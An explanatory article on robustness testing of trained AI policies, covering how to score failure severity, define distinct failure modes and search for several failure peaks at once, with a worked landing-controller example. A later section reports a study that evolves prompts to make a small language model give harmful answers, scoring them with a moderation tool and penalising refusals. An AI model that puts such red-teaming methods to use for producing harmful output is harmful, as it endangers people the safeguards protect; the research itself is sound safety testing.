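# Finding Distinct Failures When Testing the Robustness of AI Policies

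## Why test a policy for several distinct failures

Robustness testing of an AI policy means running a trained policy in many situations to find the ones where it goes wrong. A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, such as how a car steers into a parking space or how a lander fires its engines. A language model is also a policy, with text as both input and output. Most of these policies are now neural networks that learned from data or by trial and error, so testers can't find their weak spots by reading the code and have to run experiments.

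There are usually too many possible situations to test one by one, so testers often use an optimiser, a program that changes the situation step by step to make the outcome worse. Optimisers tend to find one way of breaking the policy and then return it hundreds of times with small variations. To find the different ways a policy can break, testers need a different search method.

### Runs, scenarios and oracles

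A run is one execution of the policy. The policy receives an observation and picks an action, its surroundings change in response, and this repeats until the task ends or time runs out. A scenario is everything the tester fixes for that run. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) fix only the starting configuration and change nothing after the policy's first action. In one of their benchmarks, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, a scenario is four numbers: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. A scenario can also include an opponent, as in the attacks on Go-playing programs, or consist of a prompt.

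An oracle decides whether a run counts as a failure. For the cart, a run fails if the pole leans more than 12 degrees, or the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, before 500 steps are up. In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) test a parking policy whose runs fail if the vehicle collides or does not end up parked. For AI agents that carry out instructions, *ProbeAgent* (2026) defines a test as an environment, an instruction, a checker that returns 1 or 0, and a reference solution. The reference solution shows that the test can be passed, since a tester learns nothing about a policy from a scenario that no policy could survive. Lin and colleagues likewise accept a scenario as valid only if some sequence of actions would pass it.

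A pass-or-fail result is enough for an oracle but gives an optimiser little guidance, because it doesn't show which of two passing runs came closer to failing. Testers therefore give each run a numerical severity, such as the reward the policy lost or a harm score, and the optimiser searches for scenarios with high severity.

### Failures and faults

A failure is a single run in which the policy breaks its specification. A fault is the defect in the policy that causes such runs, and one fault can cause thousands of them. In ordinary software, the fault might be a wrong line of code that a programmer can find and correct, but a neural network has no such line. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that developers can address a network's faults only by retraining it. The paper proposes clustering the failing inputs by their characteristics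 and using each cluster to represent one fault. It presents this as an approximation, which depends on the assumption that inputs in different clusters fail because of different problems in the network.

Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, use the same stand-in for image classifiers and define faults as distinct root causes of failures. They call it highly misleading to compare testing methods by failure rates, because many failures may come from only a few faults, and two test sets with the same number of failures may reveal different numbers of faults. *DeepGD* (2023) gives the example of two equal-sized subsets of one test set, where the failing inputs in the more diverse subset may reveal more faults. To support the use of clusters, Abbasishahkoo and colleagues cite earlier work that inspected heatmaps of the features in each cluster and found a common cause within clusters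 and different causes across them. That is reasonable support for still images. But a policy fails over the course of a run, and two runs that begin alike can end differently, so the features of the starting scenario may be the wrong thing to cluster. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), which deals with policies, clusters the execution traces of failing runs instead.

Nobody observes faults directly, so testers work with failure modes instead. A failure mode is a group of failures that count as the same kind under a stated definition of difference. For each mode, *ProbeAgent* requires a written description of the pattern, at least one failure that supports it, and a separate set of contrasting failures. Whatever the procedure, the number of modes found in the same set of failures depends on the definition used.

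### How a search ends up on one peak

The example used throughout is an invented one in which a controller has to land a small craft. Each scenario has two parameters, side wind and initial speed, both scaled from 0 to 1. Severity is zero for most combinations of wind and speed and rises to three peaks. Peak A, at wind 0.2 and speed 0.8, has height 1.0. Peak B, at (0.7, 0.7), has height 0.9, and peak C, at (0.9, 0.2), has height 0.6.

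To make the arithmetic possible, let each peak be a cone whose severity drops by 0.4 for every 0.1 of distance from its top, and let the oracle count a severity of 0.5 or more as a failure. With *d* for the distance from a scenario to the top of a peak, this gives

severity = max(0, 1.0 − 4*d*(A), 0.9 − 4*d*(B), 0.6 − 4*d*(C)).

The failing scenarios then form a disc around each peak. For A its radius is (1.0 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.125.

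| Peak | Side wind | Initial speed | Height | Radius of failing disc | Share of all scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 4.9% |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.100 | 3.1% |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.2% |

Now take a plain optimiser of the mutate-and-select kind. It starts with 20 random scenarios and runs the policy on each. After that it repeats one step:

1. Pick one of the 20 at random and copy it.
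2. Shift both parameters of the copy by a small random amount (the mutation) and run the policy on the result.
3. If the new scenario is at least as severe as the worst of the 20, put it in that one's place (the selection).

On average about eight of the first 20 scenarios land on the slope of some peak, and the rest score zero. The zeros go first, since any scenario with a positive severity displaces them. Scenarios near A and near B both climb for a while. But all 20 places are open to everyone, and the whole population competes for them. Once a few scenarios sit within 0.025 of the top of A, they score above 0.9, which is more than anything on B can reach, and their mutated copies push the others out one after another. When all 20 score above 0.9, no scenario on B or C can ever enter again. (With an unlucky start the crowd can gather on B before anything has climbed A, and then the search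 settles there and misses the worst case as well.)

Suppose the tester asks for 1,000 failures and the program records both parameters to three decimals. The full failing disc around A then contains about 49,000 different scenarios, and about 1,960 of them lie within 0.025 of the top of A. So the log can contain 1,000 different failures that are all at least as severe as the top of B but all lie on peak A, and the tester could not tell from the count that B and C exist.

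The search can fail to find both peaks even when they are equally high, so the problem is not only that A is worse than B. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) reviews proofs about a test problem with two peaks of equal height. Candidates are strings of *n* bits, and a string's score is the number of its ones or the number of its zeros, whichever is larger, so the all-ones string and the all-zeros string are both perfect. The algorithm is essentially the loop above, with a mutation that flips each bit with probability 1/*n*. If the population grows more slowly than *n*/log *n*, the probability of finding both peaks within *n*^(*n*−1) steps tends to zero as *n* grows.

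The population loses the second peak because of copying. Suppose the search reaches all-zeros first. Each time it picks that string as a parent, it has more than a one-in-three chance of producing an exact copy, for strings of any reasonable length, and each copy makes further copies more likely. The copies take over the population before the candidates on the other side reach their peak. After that, only a mutation that flips all *n* bits at once can produce the other peak, which has probability *n*^(−*n*), or about 5 in 10^45 for strings of 30 bits. Forbidding duplicates does not help much because, as Sudholt explains, strings that differ from the perfect one in a single bit fill the population just as well. Likewise, a tester who deletes identical scenarios from the log can still mistake near-copies of one failure for different failures. The proofs show that a search can lose a second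 peak that is no lower than the first, but they cover only a simple algorithm with a small population, so they do not show that every optimiser will do so.

This collapse is known as premature convergence, and experiments on real policies show a similar narrowing. One method that Lin and colleagues ran on the cart produced many failures because, after finding one, it concentrated on mutating it. But it found none of the failures that begin with the cart at rest near the left edge, and Lin and colleagues judged that further runs would not easily have found them either. The method was a version of MAP-Elites, which is designed to find diverse behaviours, whereas Lin and colleagues looked at how widely its scenarios spread. That difference may explain part of the result, but the result still shows that an algorithm designed for diversity can miss regions where the policy fails.

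### As many failures as possible, or as many kinds

This literature has two competing aims: finding as many failures as possible and finding distinct ones. Xu and colleagues argue for the first, so that developers can deal with the weaknesses before deployment. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue for the second and against collecting inputs that trigger similar car crashes. But Xu and colleagues also want their failures to span a broad range of behaviours. After leaving out exact replays of known failures, they check whether the rest are merely small perturbations of one another.

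One reason to simply count failures is that a single simulator run can last tens of seconds, and a tester who only counts can use every run to look for more failures, without first deciding what makes two of them different. Counts also help estimate how often the policy fails, which matters when deciding whether to deploy it. Lin and colleagues recorded 226 failures in 100,000 random runs of their cart policy, and 56 in another 100,000 runs of a policy that has to drive a car out of a valley. The cart policy's failure rate was therefore 0.23%, so random testing should need about 440 runs on average to find its first failure, and in their 20 repetitions it needed 491.5.

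Failure rates also help in deciding what to repair first. In the landing example, the policy fails in 8.2% of uniformly random scenarios. Removing A alone would lower that to 3.3%, while removing C would hardly change it, so A is the obvious choice if there is time for only one repair.

However, this argument needs random sampling, and the optimiser found its 1,000 failures by deliberately searching where the policy fails. Their number depends on the search and its budget, and is almost no guide to how often the policy fails. Even the 8.2% holds only if wind and speed are uniformly distributed in real use. A craft that mostly lands slowly in strong side wind will meet C far more often than A, and C is the peak that random testing is least likely to find, with only about one run in 510 hitting it.

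The case for kinds rests on what people do with the results:

- **Repair.** Developers fix a network by retraining it. A thousand scenarios from A contain no example of what goes wrong at B or C, so there is little reason to expect that training on them would help there.
- **Coverage.** For a neural network it is hard to say how much of its behaviour a test has exercised. The range of different failures gives at least a partial measure, although a search that finds only one kind may have looked in only one place.
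- **Explanation.** "It brakes too late at high speed and it drifts in strong wind" describes a policy's limits in a way that a failure count cannot.

Searching for distinct failures also has drawbacks. The tester must define what counts as different before the search begins, and a poor definition yields a long list of failure modes that are not meaningfully different. The search for variety may also delay the first failure. In the experiments of Lin and colleagues, MAP-Elites needed 1,616.5 scenarios on average to find a first failure of the cart policy, about three times as many as random testing. For the car in the valley, MAP-Elites was faster, needing 656.1 scenarios against 2,177.1 for random testing. Time to first failure is a slightly unfair measure of a method designed for breadth, but it matters to a tester limited to 500 runs.

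On balance, looking for distinct kinds of failure seems more useful when someone intends to repair the policy, because they need to know what is broken. Estimating the failure rate requires a separate random sample. Using one optimised search for both gives a bad estimate of the rate and, quite possibly, finds only one failure mode.

### Several peaks and several behaviours

There are two established ways to ask an optimiser for more than one answer, and they differ in where they measure distance. Multimodal optimisation looks for several peaks in the space of scenarios. In the definition that Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, give, it returns every scenario that scores higher than all others within some distance ε of it, and for the landing controller that means A, B and C. Quality-diversity search compares scenarios by what happened in the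 run. Each run yields a severity and a descriptor, a short vector such as the place and speed of touchdown, and the search keeps the most severe scenario it can find for each region of descriptor values. The results can differ in both directions. If the craft strikes the pad in the same manner at A and at B, quality-diversity search may keep only one of the two. It will also keep scenarios halfway up a slope, which are no peaks at all, provided that the landing went differently there. Hagg, Gaier and colleagues (2025), in *Full Domain Analysis in Fluid Dynamics*, describe the trade-off that follows from this, at least for design problems: quality-diversity search gives the more diverse set, multimodal optimisation a less diverse one with better scores. (A third family, multi-objective search, keeps solutions that strike different trade-offs between several criteria. As *An Analysis of Phenotypic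 Diversity in Multi-Solution Optimization* (2021) puts it, the families differ mainly in the context in which they maintain diversity.)

Both approaches descend from niching, the practice of letting a candidate survive if it beats its close neighbours, even when better candidates exist elsewhere. Hagg and colleagues trace the idea to work by John Holland and Kenneth De Jong in 1975. Researchers first used niching to help a search find one good optimum. Almost two decades later they began using it to return several, which led to multimodal optimisation. Quality-diversity search came later, from evolutionary robotics, where researchers wanted robots with many different behaviours and began to reward novelty instead of performance, which they called novelty search. According to Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues, MAP-Elites started as a simple algorithm for plotting how good solutions spread over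 a range of features, and proved surprisingly effective at producing them. All this work searched for robot controllers for a fixed task. In 2024, Mazouni and colleagues introduced the use of quality-diversity search for policy testing, where the search varies the scenario instead of the controller.

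## Defining severity and difference before the search

Before the search starts, the tester has to define how to score the severity of a run and when two failures count as different. The optimiser moves towards high-scoring runs, so if a failure scores no higher than a safe run, the optimiser will find it only by luck. It also discards any failure that, under the tester's definition, doesn't count as different from a more severe one.

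### Verdicts, rewards and distances

The simplest severity score is the oracle's verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. In the landing example, an optimiser just outside the tiny disc at C would get the same score as one on the far side of the map. Mazouni and colleagues saw the lack of any other objective as a reason to search for new behaviour instead.

Running each scenario several times and scoring the failure rate helps a little. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, for robot policies that work from camera images and a written instruction. With four runs per environment, the rate can take only five values, so many candidates tie. They also set the score to zero if all four runs fail, because they wanted environments in which the policy could still succeed. This rules out environments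 where the task is impossible, but also many where it is possible and the policy fails most often. If a policy fails 90% of the time in some environment, it will fail all four runs with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and that environment will then get the same score as one where the policy never fails.

Policies trained by trial and error already come with a reward, so many testers use lost reward as severity. How well this works depends on the task. In the cart benchmark of Lin and colleagues, every run that keeps the pole up for 500 steps earns exactly 500, so among passing runs the reward carries no information at all. Their lunar lander is worse in a way, because some scenarios in the middle of the range earn low rewards although the craft lands safely, and an optimiser that looks for low rewards will go there. In the task of driving a car out of a valley, low-reward passes surround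 the failing region and lead the search towards it. MDPFuzz, a testing tool that relies mainly on reward, needed only 96 scenarios on average to find a first failure of the valley car, less than a twentieth of what random testing needed. On the cart it needed 2,341.4, almost five times as many as random testing. (These counts leave out the 2,000 passing scenarios that MDPFuzz needs as preparation.)

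If the specification consists of thresholds, the tester can measure how far a run stayed from breaking them. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) gives the example of a car that must reach 80 km/h within 10 seconds. A run that peaks at 100 km/h scores 20, and a run that only just gets to 80 scores 0. The general rules, as *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) lists them, are short:

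- For "*v* must be at least *ε*" the margin is *v* − *ε*, and for "*v* must be at most *ε*" it is *ε* − *v*.
- For two requirements joined by "and", take the smaller margin.
- For two requirements joined by "or", take the larger one.

A requirement that must hold throughout a run has to hold at every moment, so its margin for the run is the smallest margin at any moment. A positive margin means the run passed and a negative one means it failed (*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, 2019), so severity is the margin with its sign reversed. On the cart, two runs that both earn a reward of 500 now differ in severity if the pole leaned as far as 11 degrees in one and 3 degrees in the other.

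Distances mislead when the requirements come in different units. Suppose the pole leans 11 of its permitted 12 degrees, and the cart strays 1.5 of its permitted 2.4 units. The cart has the smaller raw margin, 0.9 against the pole's 1, so the search will favour pushing the cart further out. But the pole has used 92% of its allowance and the cart only 63%. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.08 for the pole and 0.38 for the cart, so the search will then favour the pole. Margins in metres or degrees also leave out time, so a craft that reaches the pad a second before the deadline can score the same as one that gets there early. Other versions of the margin measure the time left instead.

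### Regret

None of these scores separates a scenario that the policy handles badly from one that nobody could handle. Regret does, at least in principle. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, define it for a policy π and a scenario θ as

regret(π, θ) = *U*(π\*, θ) − *U*(π, θ),

where *U* is the expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less, and π\* is the best possible policy for that scenario. If a crash is unavoidable and costs every policy the same, regret is zero, while lost reward would put that scenario near the top of the list.

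Nobody has π\* for a hard task, so testers have to estimate regret. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) tested TiZero, a program that plays simulated football, against 51 stand-ins for the best policy: 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three bots that come with the game. A run is worth 1 if the side being evaluated scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither happens. From each starting position, a stand-in plays against TiZero, then TiZero plays against itself. The estimated regret is the stand-in's average value over four repetitions minus TiZero's. If the stand-in scores in three runs and the fourth is goalless, its average is 0.75. If TiZero in its place scores once, concedes twice and has one goalless run, its average is −0.25, and the estimated regret is 1.

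The best policy does at least as well as any stand-in, so the estimate is a lower bound on regret, apart from the noise of four runs. It also shows that a better result was possible, even if the stand-in is a weak player overall. But it misses positions that all 51 stand-ins play as badly as TiZero. Since 48 of them are earlier versions of the same program, they may well share some of its weaknesses.

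Other estimates of regret, which come from work on generating training levels for learning agents, can mislead testers. One common formula takes the highest reward the agent has ever earned on a level and subtracts the reward it expects at each step, averaged over the run. Mead and colleagues point out that this needs at least one very good run, which is unlikely on the hardest levels. Another formula averages only the moments when the agent did better than expected, which seems close to the opposite of regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found that the approximations in use correlated with success rate rather than regret. A tester who maximised such a score could therefore collect scenarios that the policy passes.

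The replacement that Mead and colleagues propose looks for the most promising moment of a run. Let *V*(*s*) be the reward the policy can expect from state *s* onwards. If the outcome of every action is certain and *V* is exact, then

regret ≥ max over *t* (reward earned up to *t* + *V*(*s*ₜ)) − *V*(*s*₀),

leaving out the discount on later rewards. Take a maze that pays 1 at the exit. The agent expects 0.2 at the start, wanders to a corridor where it expects 0.9, and then turns the wrong way. A better policy could have gone to the same corridor and carried on from there, so regret is at least 0.7. In practice *V* is itself a learned estimate. If the exit is walled off and *V* is still 0.9 in the corridor, the formula reports a regret of 0.7 in a maze that nobody can solve. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to every level the agent has never solved, which has the same cost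 as the rule that Zhao and colleagues use.

Even exact regret can mislead, because it can be high when the policy has no way to do better. If a policy must choose between two doors and can't see which one is safe, it will do worse on average than a π\* that always picks the safe door, and training can't close the gap. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) discusses this problem and describes an alternative called learnability, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for a success rate *p*. Learnability is useful for choosing training levels but is a poor measure of severity for testing, because a scenario that the policy fails 90% of the time gets the same score, 0.09, as one it fails 10% of the time.

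For a control policy with explicit limits, a scaled distance to violation is probably the best default, because it needs no second policy and still varies among passing runs. Regret is worth the extra runs when many scenarios may be impossible and reasonable stand-in policies are available.

### Four definitions of difference

Severity ranks the failures but doesn't group them. The table lists six failures of the landing controller. Its last column gives the change to the controller that removes each failure, which a tester would learn only by trying repairs.

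| Failure | Wind | Speed | During the run | Final state | Change that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Brakes late | Hits the pad too fast | Earlier braking |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.85 | Brakes late | Hits the pad too fast | Earlier braking |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.75 | Brakes late, then tilts | Lands beside the pad | Earlier braking |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | Swings from side to side | Hits the pad too fast | Wind correction |
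| 5 | 0.72 | 0.66 | Swings from side to side | Lands beside the pad | Wind correction |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Drifts downwind | Lands beside the pad | Wind correction |

Grouping the failures by input, with those within 0.15 of each other counted as one kind, gives three kinds: 1 to 3, 4 and 5, and 6. Grouping them by behaviour during the run gives four. Final state and cause each give two kinds, but grouping by final state puts failures 1, 2 and 4 together, while grouping by cause puts 1, 2 and 3 together. Two testers can therefore agree on the number of kinds and still disagree about what is wrong with the controller.

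Defining difference by input takes the least computation, because the tester can compare scenarios before running any of them. Lin and colleagues used a version of this definition to measure how evenly each method spread its 10,000 scenarios, whether or not those scenarios failed. They also found that failing scenarios form both compact blocks and isolated points. Grouping failures by a distance threshold will make each block one or a few kinds of failure and each isolated point a separate kind, which may exaggerate the importance of the isolated points.

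Difference by behaviour compares what the policy did during a run, such as braking late or drifting. It separates runs that begin alike and then diverge, but it needs a record of the whole run and a way to summarise it. Difference by final state needs only the last line of that record, and the rationale is that the end of a run results from everything before it. However, it doesn't separate the late brake from the swing in the table, because both end in a hard landing.

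A developer wants to know what causes a policy's failures. For a neural network, a workable definition is that two failures share a cause if the same change to the policy removes both. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar experiment on sets of failures instead of pairs. They collected failing environments by random sampling, with a plain optimiser and with a diversity search. They then retrained each robot policy on its own successful runs in one of these sets and measured its success in held-out environments from all three. Retraining a policy called π0.5 on the plain optimiser's set raised its success in that set from 55.0% to 69.2%, and in the diversity search's set from 38.0% to 70.5%, so many failures in the two sets seem to share a cause. Retraining another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, on the random set raised its success in that set from 56.3% to 82.3%, but in the diversity search's set only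 from 47.2% to 50.8%, so most of the failures in the diversity search's set probably have other causes.

The test can fail, as it did for the third policy, π0-FAST. Retraining that policy on the plain optimiser's set lowered its success on the same set from 27.9% to 24.8%. If a repair doesn't remove the failures it targets, it can't be used to tell which other failures share their cause.

The answer also depends on how large a change the tester allows. Complete retraining might remove all six landing failures, which would then count as having one cause, while patches that each fix a single combination of wind and speed would give six causes. In a fair comparison, the tester fixes the kind of change and the training budget in advance, and includes a control in which the policy trains equally long on scenarios it already passes, since extra training alone may remove some failures. The failures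 also don't always divide into separate groups. One change may remove both *a* and *b*, and another both *b* and *c*, while none removes both *a* and *c*.

Retraining after every new failure takes far too much compute to guide a search. The search therefore groups failures by input, behaviour or final state as a proxy for cause, and the tester later checks a few of the groups by repair.

### Descriptors for a run

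A descriptor turns the chosen kind of difference into numbers. Most testers write it by hand. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (2024), which deals with robots working alongside people, gives the clutter of the scene and the rationality of the human as examples. Samvelyan and colleagues describe a football scenario by 42 numbers, the coordinates of 20 players and the ball, but use only the ball's two coordinates as the descriptor. They divide the pitch into 160 cells, so a developer can see where TiZero plays badly. The archive has one place per cell for each of the 51 stand-ins, or 8,160 in all. TiZero's weaknesses included misjudging the offside rule and scoring own goals, but if two such failures start with the ball in the same cell, the archive keeps only one of them for each stand-in. Many of the places may also hold the same weakness, found with different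 stand-ins.

With a learned descriptor, developers don't have to guess which features matter. Zhao and colleagues record the activity of the robot policy's last layer before it chooses an action and average it over the four runs. They then compress the thousand or more resulting numbers to two with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. The two numbers keep about half of the variation, and nobody knows in advance whether the lost half matters for failures. They are also hard to interpret, so a developer can tell that two environments differ but not how. Zhao and colleagues make the recording at the start of the run, so it captures how the policy perceives the scene, not what it does later. This may help if the fault lies in perception, since two scenes that the policy confuses will probably get similar numbers.

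The signature transform is a general descriptor for the whole course of a run. Feiden, Paparella and Garcke (2024), in *Generalizing Diversity with the Signature Transform*, treat the run as a path *X* with one component for time and one for each recorded quantity, and rescale time to go from 0 to 1. Each coefficient belongs to a list of components *i*₁, …, *i*ₙ and has the value

*s* = ∫ *X*′(*i*₁, *u*₁) ⋯ *X*′(*i*ₙ, *u*ₙ) d*u*₁ ⋯ d*u*ₙ, over 0 < *u*₁ < ⋯ < *u*ₙ < 1,

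where *X*′(*i*, *u*) is the rate of change of component *i* at time *u*.

With one component in the list, the coefficient is the total change in that quantity. With two, it also depends on the order of the changes. Suppose a craft changes both its speed and its angle by 1 during a run. If it changes speed first and then angle, the coefficient for (speed, angle) is 1, because every change of speed comes before every change of angle. If it changes angle first, the coefficient is 0. A final-state descriptor would give the two runs identical values.

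For *d* recorded quantities and lists of up to *N* components, there are (*d* + 1) + (*d* + 1)² + ⋯ + (*d* + 1)ᴺ coefficients. The cart has four quantities, so *N* = 3 gives 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 coefficients. A robot with 47 quantities would need 112,944, which is hardly practical unless the tester first selects which quantities to use. The tester can average the coefficients over several runs of a random scenario and compare two averages by ordinary distance. Rescaling time makes runs of different lengths comparable, but it also makes a quick crash and a slow one along the same path look identical unless the tester records duration separately.

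Feiden and colleagues compared this descriptor with a final-state one on the cart, but they were searching for varied controllers, not varied failures. Both searches had 625 cells. The final-state search, which used the last cart position and pole angle, filled 612 cells with working controllers, while the signature search filled only 127. They then tested 400 combinations of gravity and pole length, using the best controller from each collection for each combination. The signature collection averaged 255.5 points out of 500, and the final-state collection averaged 146.6. The larger collection was therefore less varied in this respect, and most of its differences in final state did not help when conditions changed. Feiden and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal, and whether signatures separate failures equally well remains to be tested.

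### Scale, threshold and grid size

Even with the descriptor fixed, the number of distinct failures depends on how the tester measures and divides the descriptor. If the landing data record speed from 0 to 100 but wind from 0 to 1, wind barely affects the distance between failures. Failure 3 is then about as far from failure 1, which shares its cause (5.00), as from failure 4, which doesn't (5.03). Putting every component on a common range prevents this, but it also treats all components as equally important.

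Lowering the input distance for "same kind" from 0.15 to 0.05 increases the number of kinds among the six failures from three to five. With a grid, the grouping also depends on where the lines fall. The six failures occupy three cells on a 2 × 2 grid of wind and speed, and five on a 10 × 10 grid. On the 10 × 10 grid, failures 4 and 5 are in different cells although they are only 0.045 apart, while failures 1 and 2 share a cell at a distance of 0.071.

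In a very fine grid, similar failures almost never compete for the same cell. Zhao and colleagues used 100 × 100 cells and a budget of 3,200 runs, or 800 environments at four runs each. The search could fill at most 8% of the cells, so the number of occupied cells may mostly reflect how many failing environments it tried. But they also checked diversity by comparing images of the starting scenes, and on that measure the diversity search beat both baselines.

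An archive can also work without a fixed grid. The archive in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) accepts every behaviour until it is full. After that, a new behaviour gets its own cell only if it is farther from every existing cell than the two closest cells are from each other. The new cell then replaces one of those two. This distance threshold adapts to the data, which removes one arbitrary choice. But a full archive always has as many cells as the tester allowed, so its size doesn't show how many failure modes there are.

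### Grouping prompts into species

Text has no natural axes like wind and speed, so every comparison between prompts depends on a model of language. In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested how much this dependence matters. Their search evolves prompts that lead Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, to produce harmful answers. Severity is the score from 0 to 1 that OpenAI's moderation tool gives an answer for illicit content, multiplied by 0.85 if the answer is a refusal. The search groups similar prompts into species and uses these groups to choose which prompts to mutate or combine next.

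They compared two measures of difference. The embedding distance turns each prompt into 384 numbers and takes (1 − cosine similarity) / 2. Non-entailment uses a model that reads two texts and estimates the probability *P* that one implies the other:

*d*(*p*, *q*) = 1 − ½ [*P*(*p* implies *q*) + *P*(*q* implies *p*)].

It is small only if each prompt implies the other.

They combined each measure with two ways of forming species. In leader-follower clustering, the most severe prompt in a species is its leader, and a new prompt joins if it is close enough to that leader. Density clustering uses an incremental form of the DBSCAN algorithm and has no leaders. A prompt is a core point if at least a set number of prompts, including itself, lie within the threshold of it. Core points within the threshold of each other belong to the same species, and prompts on the edge join the species of a core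 point they are close to.

Shelar and Desell first applied all four combinations to a fixed archive of 3,139 prompts from five preliminary runs. They then ran ten complete searches per combination, each with 2,000 evaluations and the same 50 starting prompts. The threshold was 0.10 throughout, and the minimum for a core point was 2 with embeddings and 5 with non-entailment.

| Measure and grouping | Species in the archive | Prompts without a species | Share of assigned prompts in the largest species | Off-topic members | Species after a search (median) | Mean severity of the top 50 (median) |
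|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding, leader-follower | 356 | 30% | 6% | 0.14% | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embedding, density | 167 | 25% | 14% | 1.7% | 55 | 0.80 |
| Non-entailment, leader-follower | 463 | 50% | 2% | 6.6% | 60.5 | 0.63 |
| Non-entailment, density | 10 | 39% | 96% | 80.6% | 2 | 0.80 |

The same 3,139 prompts thus form from 10 to 463 species. The threshold matters as much as the method. With embeddings and density clustering, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.30 reduces the number of species from 237 to one, while leader-follower clustering still finds 123 at 0.30. At a threshold of 0.10, raising the minimum for a core point from 2 to 5 cuts the number of species from density clustering from 167 to 89.

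Density clustering merges unlike prompts because it checks only the distances between neighbours. If five prompts lie in a row, each 0.08 from the next, every step is below the threshold of 0.10. With a minimum of 2, all five become one species, although the first and last are 0.32 apart. A leader in the middle would accept only its two direct neighbours. One ambiguous prompt between two topics is enough to join everything on both sides, and a search is likely to find more such prompts as it collects more data.

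These bridges did far more harm with non-entailment. At the threshold of 0.10, it linked fewer pairs of prompts than the embeddings did, yet it connected 61% of the archive in one group, compared with 11% for embeddings. When Shelar and Desell raised the non-entailment threshold until both measures linked about the same share of pairs, the largest species still held 96% of the assigned prompts. Part of the reason may be that non-entailment doesn't behave like a distance. In the most extreme case in their random checks, two steps that together measured less than 0.16 connected prompts at least 0.84 apart. Such violations occurred in only 0.34% of the checks, but a few are enough to join dissimilar prompts.

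In the complete searches, the number of species was a poor measure of diversity. Shelar and Desell measured the diversity of the 50 most severe prompts with an embedding model that had not been used to form the species. This diversity declined in every combination as the search went on, and combinations with more species did not consistently end with more varied prompts. The combination with a median of two species tied for the highest severity. Density clustering looks better than leader-follower on severity, but the 95% intervals for the difference, −0.113 to 0.215 with embeddings and −0.004 to 0.315 with non-entailment, both include zero. The two groupings also differ in which prompts they keep as possible parents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clustering.

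With embeddings and density clustering, the 21 species whose best prompt scored above 0.9 for severity carried 20 different topic labels. With non-entailment and density clustering, 70 prompts in that range belonged to no species. They covered seven topics, and 34 of them descended from one starting prompt about attacking databases. A tester who counted each unassigned prompt as a separate failure would have reported 70, many of them probably paraphrases of one another. The labels come from the 50 starting prompts, so they can't be used to detect topics missing from that set. They also describe only what a prompt asks for, so two prompts with different labels may succeed because of the same weakness in the model.

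## Searching for several peaks at once with niching

In the landing example, the plain optimiser ended up with all 20 scenarios on peak A. Niching methods try to prevent this by letting each scenario compete only with its neighbours, which here means scenarios with similar wind and speed. Most of these methods require the tester to choose a distance in advance, and many of their problems come from that choice.

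### Independent restarts

Instead of niching, a tester can run an ordinary optimiser many times from random starting points and collect the peaks it reaches. The searches can run in parallel, and the tester only has to choose a distance when removing duplicates.

Many restarts, however, find the same peak again. *Avoiding Redundant Restarts in Multimodal Global Optimization* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) compares this to collecting coupons. If a restart is equally likely to end on any of *q* peaks, finding them all takes *q* × (1 + 1/2 + ⋯ + 1/*q*) restarts on average, which is 5.5 for three peaks and 29.3 for ten. Unequal peaks take longer. Suppose that each climb on the landing map ends at the top of the slope where it began. Of the starting points that lie on a slope, 44% are on A, 40% on B and 16% on C, so finding all three takes about 7.4 climbs on average. This figure excludes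 the 60% of random starts that have a severity of zero and no slope to follow.

In one example with four peaks, de Nobel and colleagues found that 8 of 12 restarts ended on a peak that an earlier restart had already reached. A popular variant wastes even more runs because it doubles the population after each restart, so the late duplicates use the most. Corne and Lones (2018), in *Evolutionary Algorithms*, add that the way an optimiser picks its starting points may favour some peaks over others, and that repeating the search doesn't guarantee finding them all.

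### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing, which David Goldberg and Jon Richardson proposed in the late 1980s, makes crowded scenarios less attractive. If scenario *i* has severity *f*(*i*), its shared severity is

*f*′(*i*) = *f*(*i*) / Σⱼ sh(*d*(*i*, *j*)), with sh(*d*) = 1 − *d*/*r* if *d* < *r*, and 0 otherwise.

Here *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between scenarios *i* and *j*, and *r* is the niche radius. The sum includes the scenario itself, which contributes sh(0) = 1, so a scenario with no neighbours keeps its full severity.

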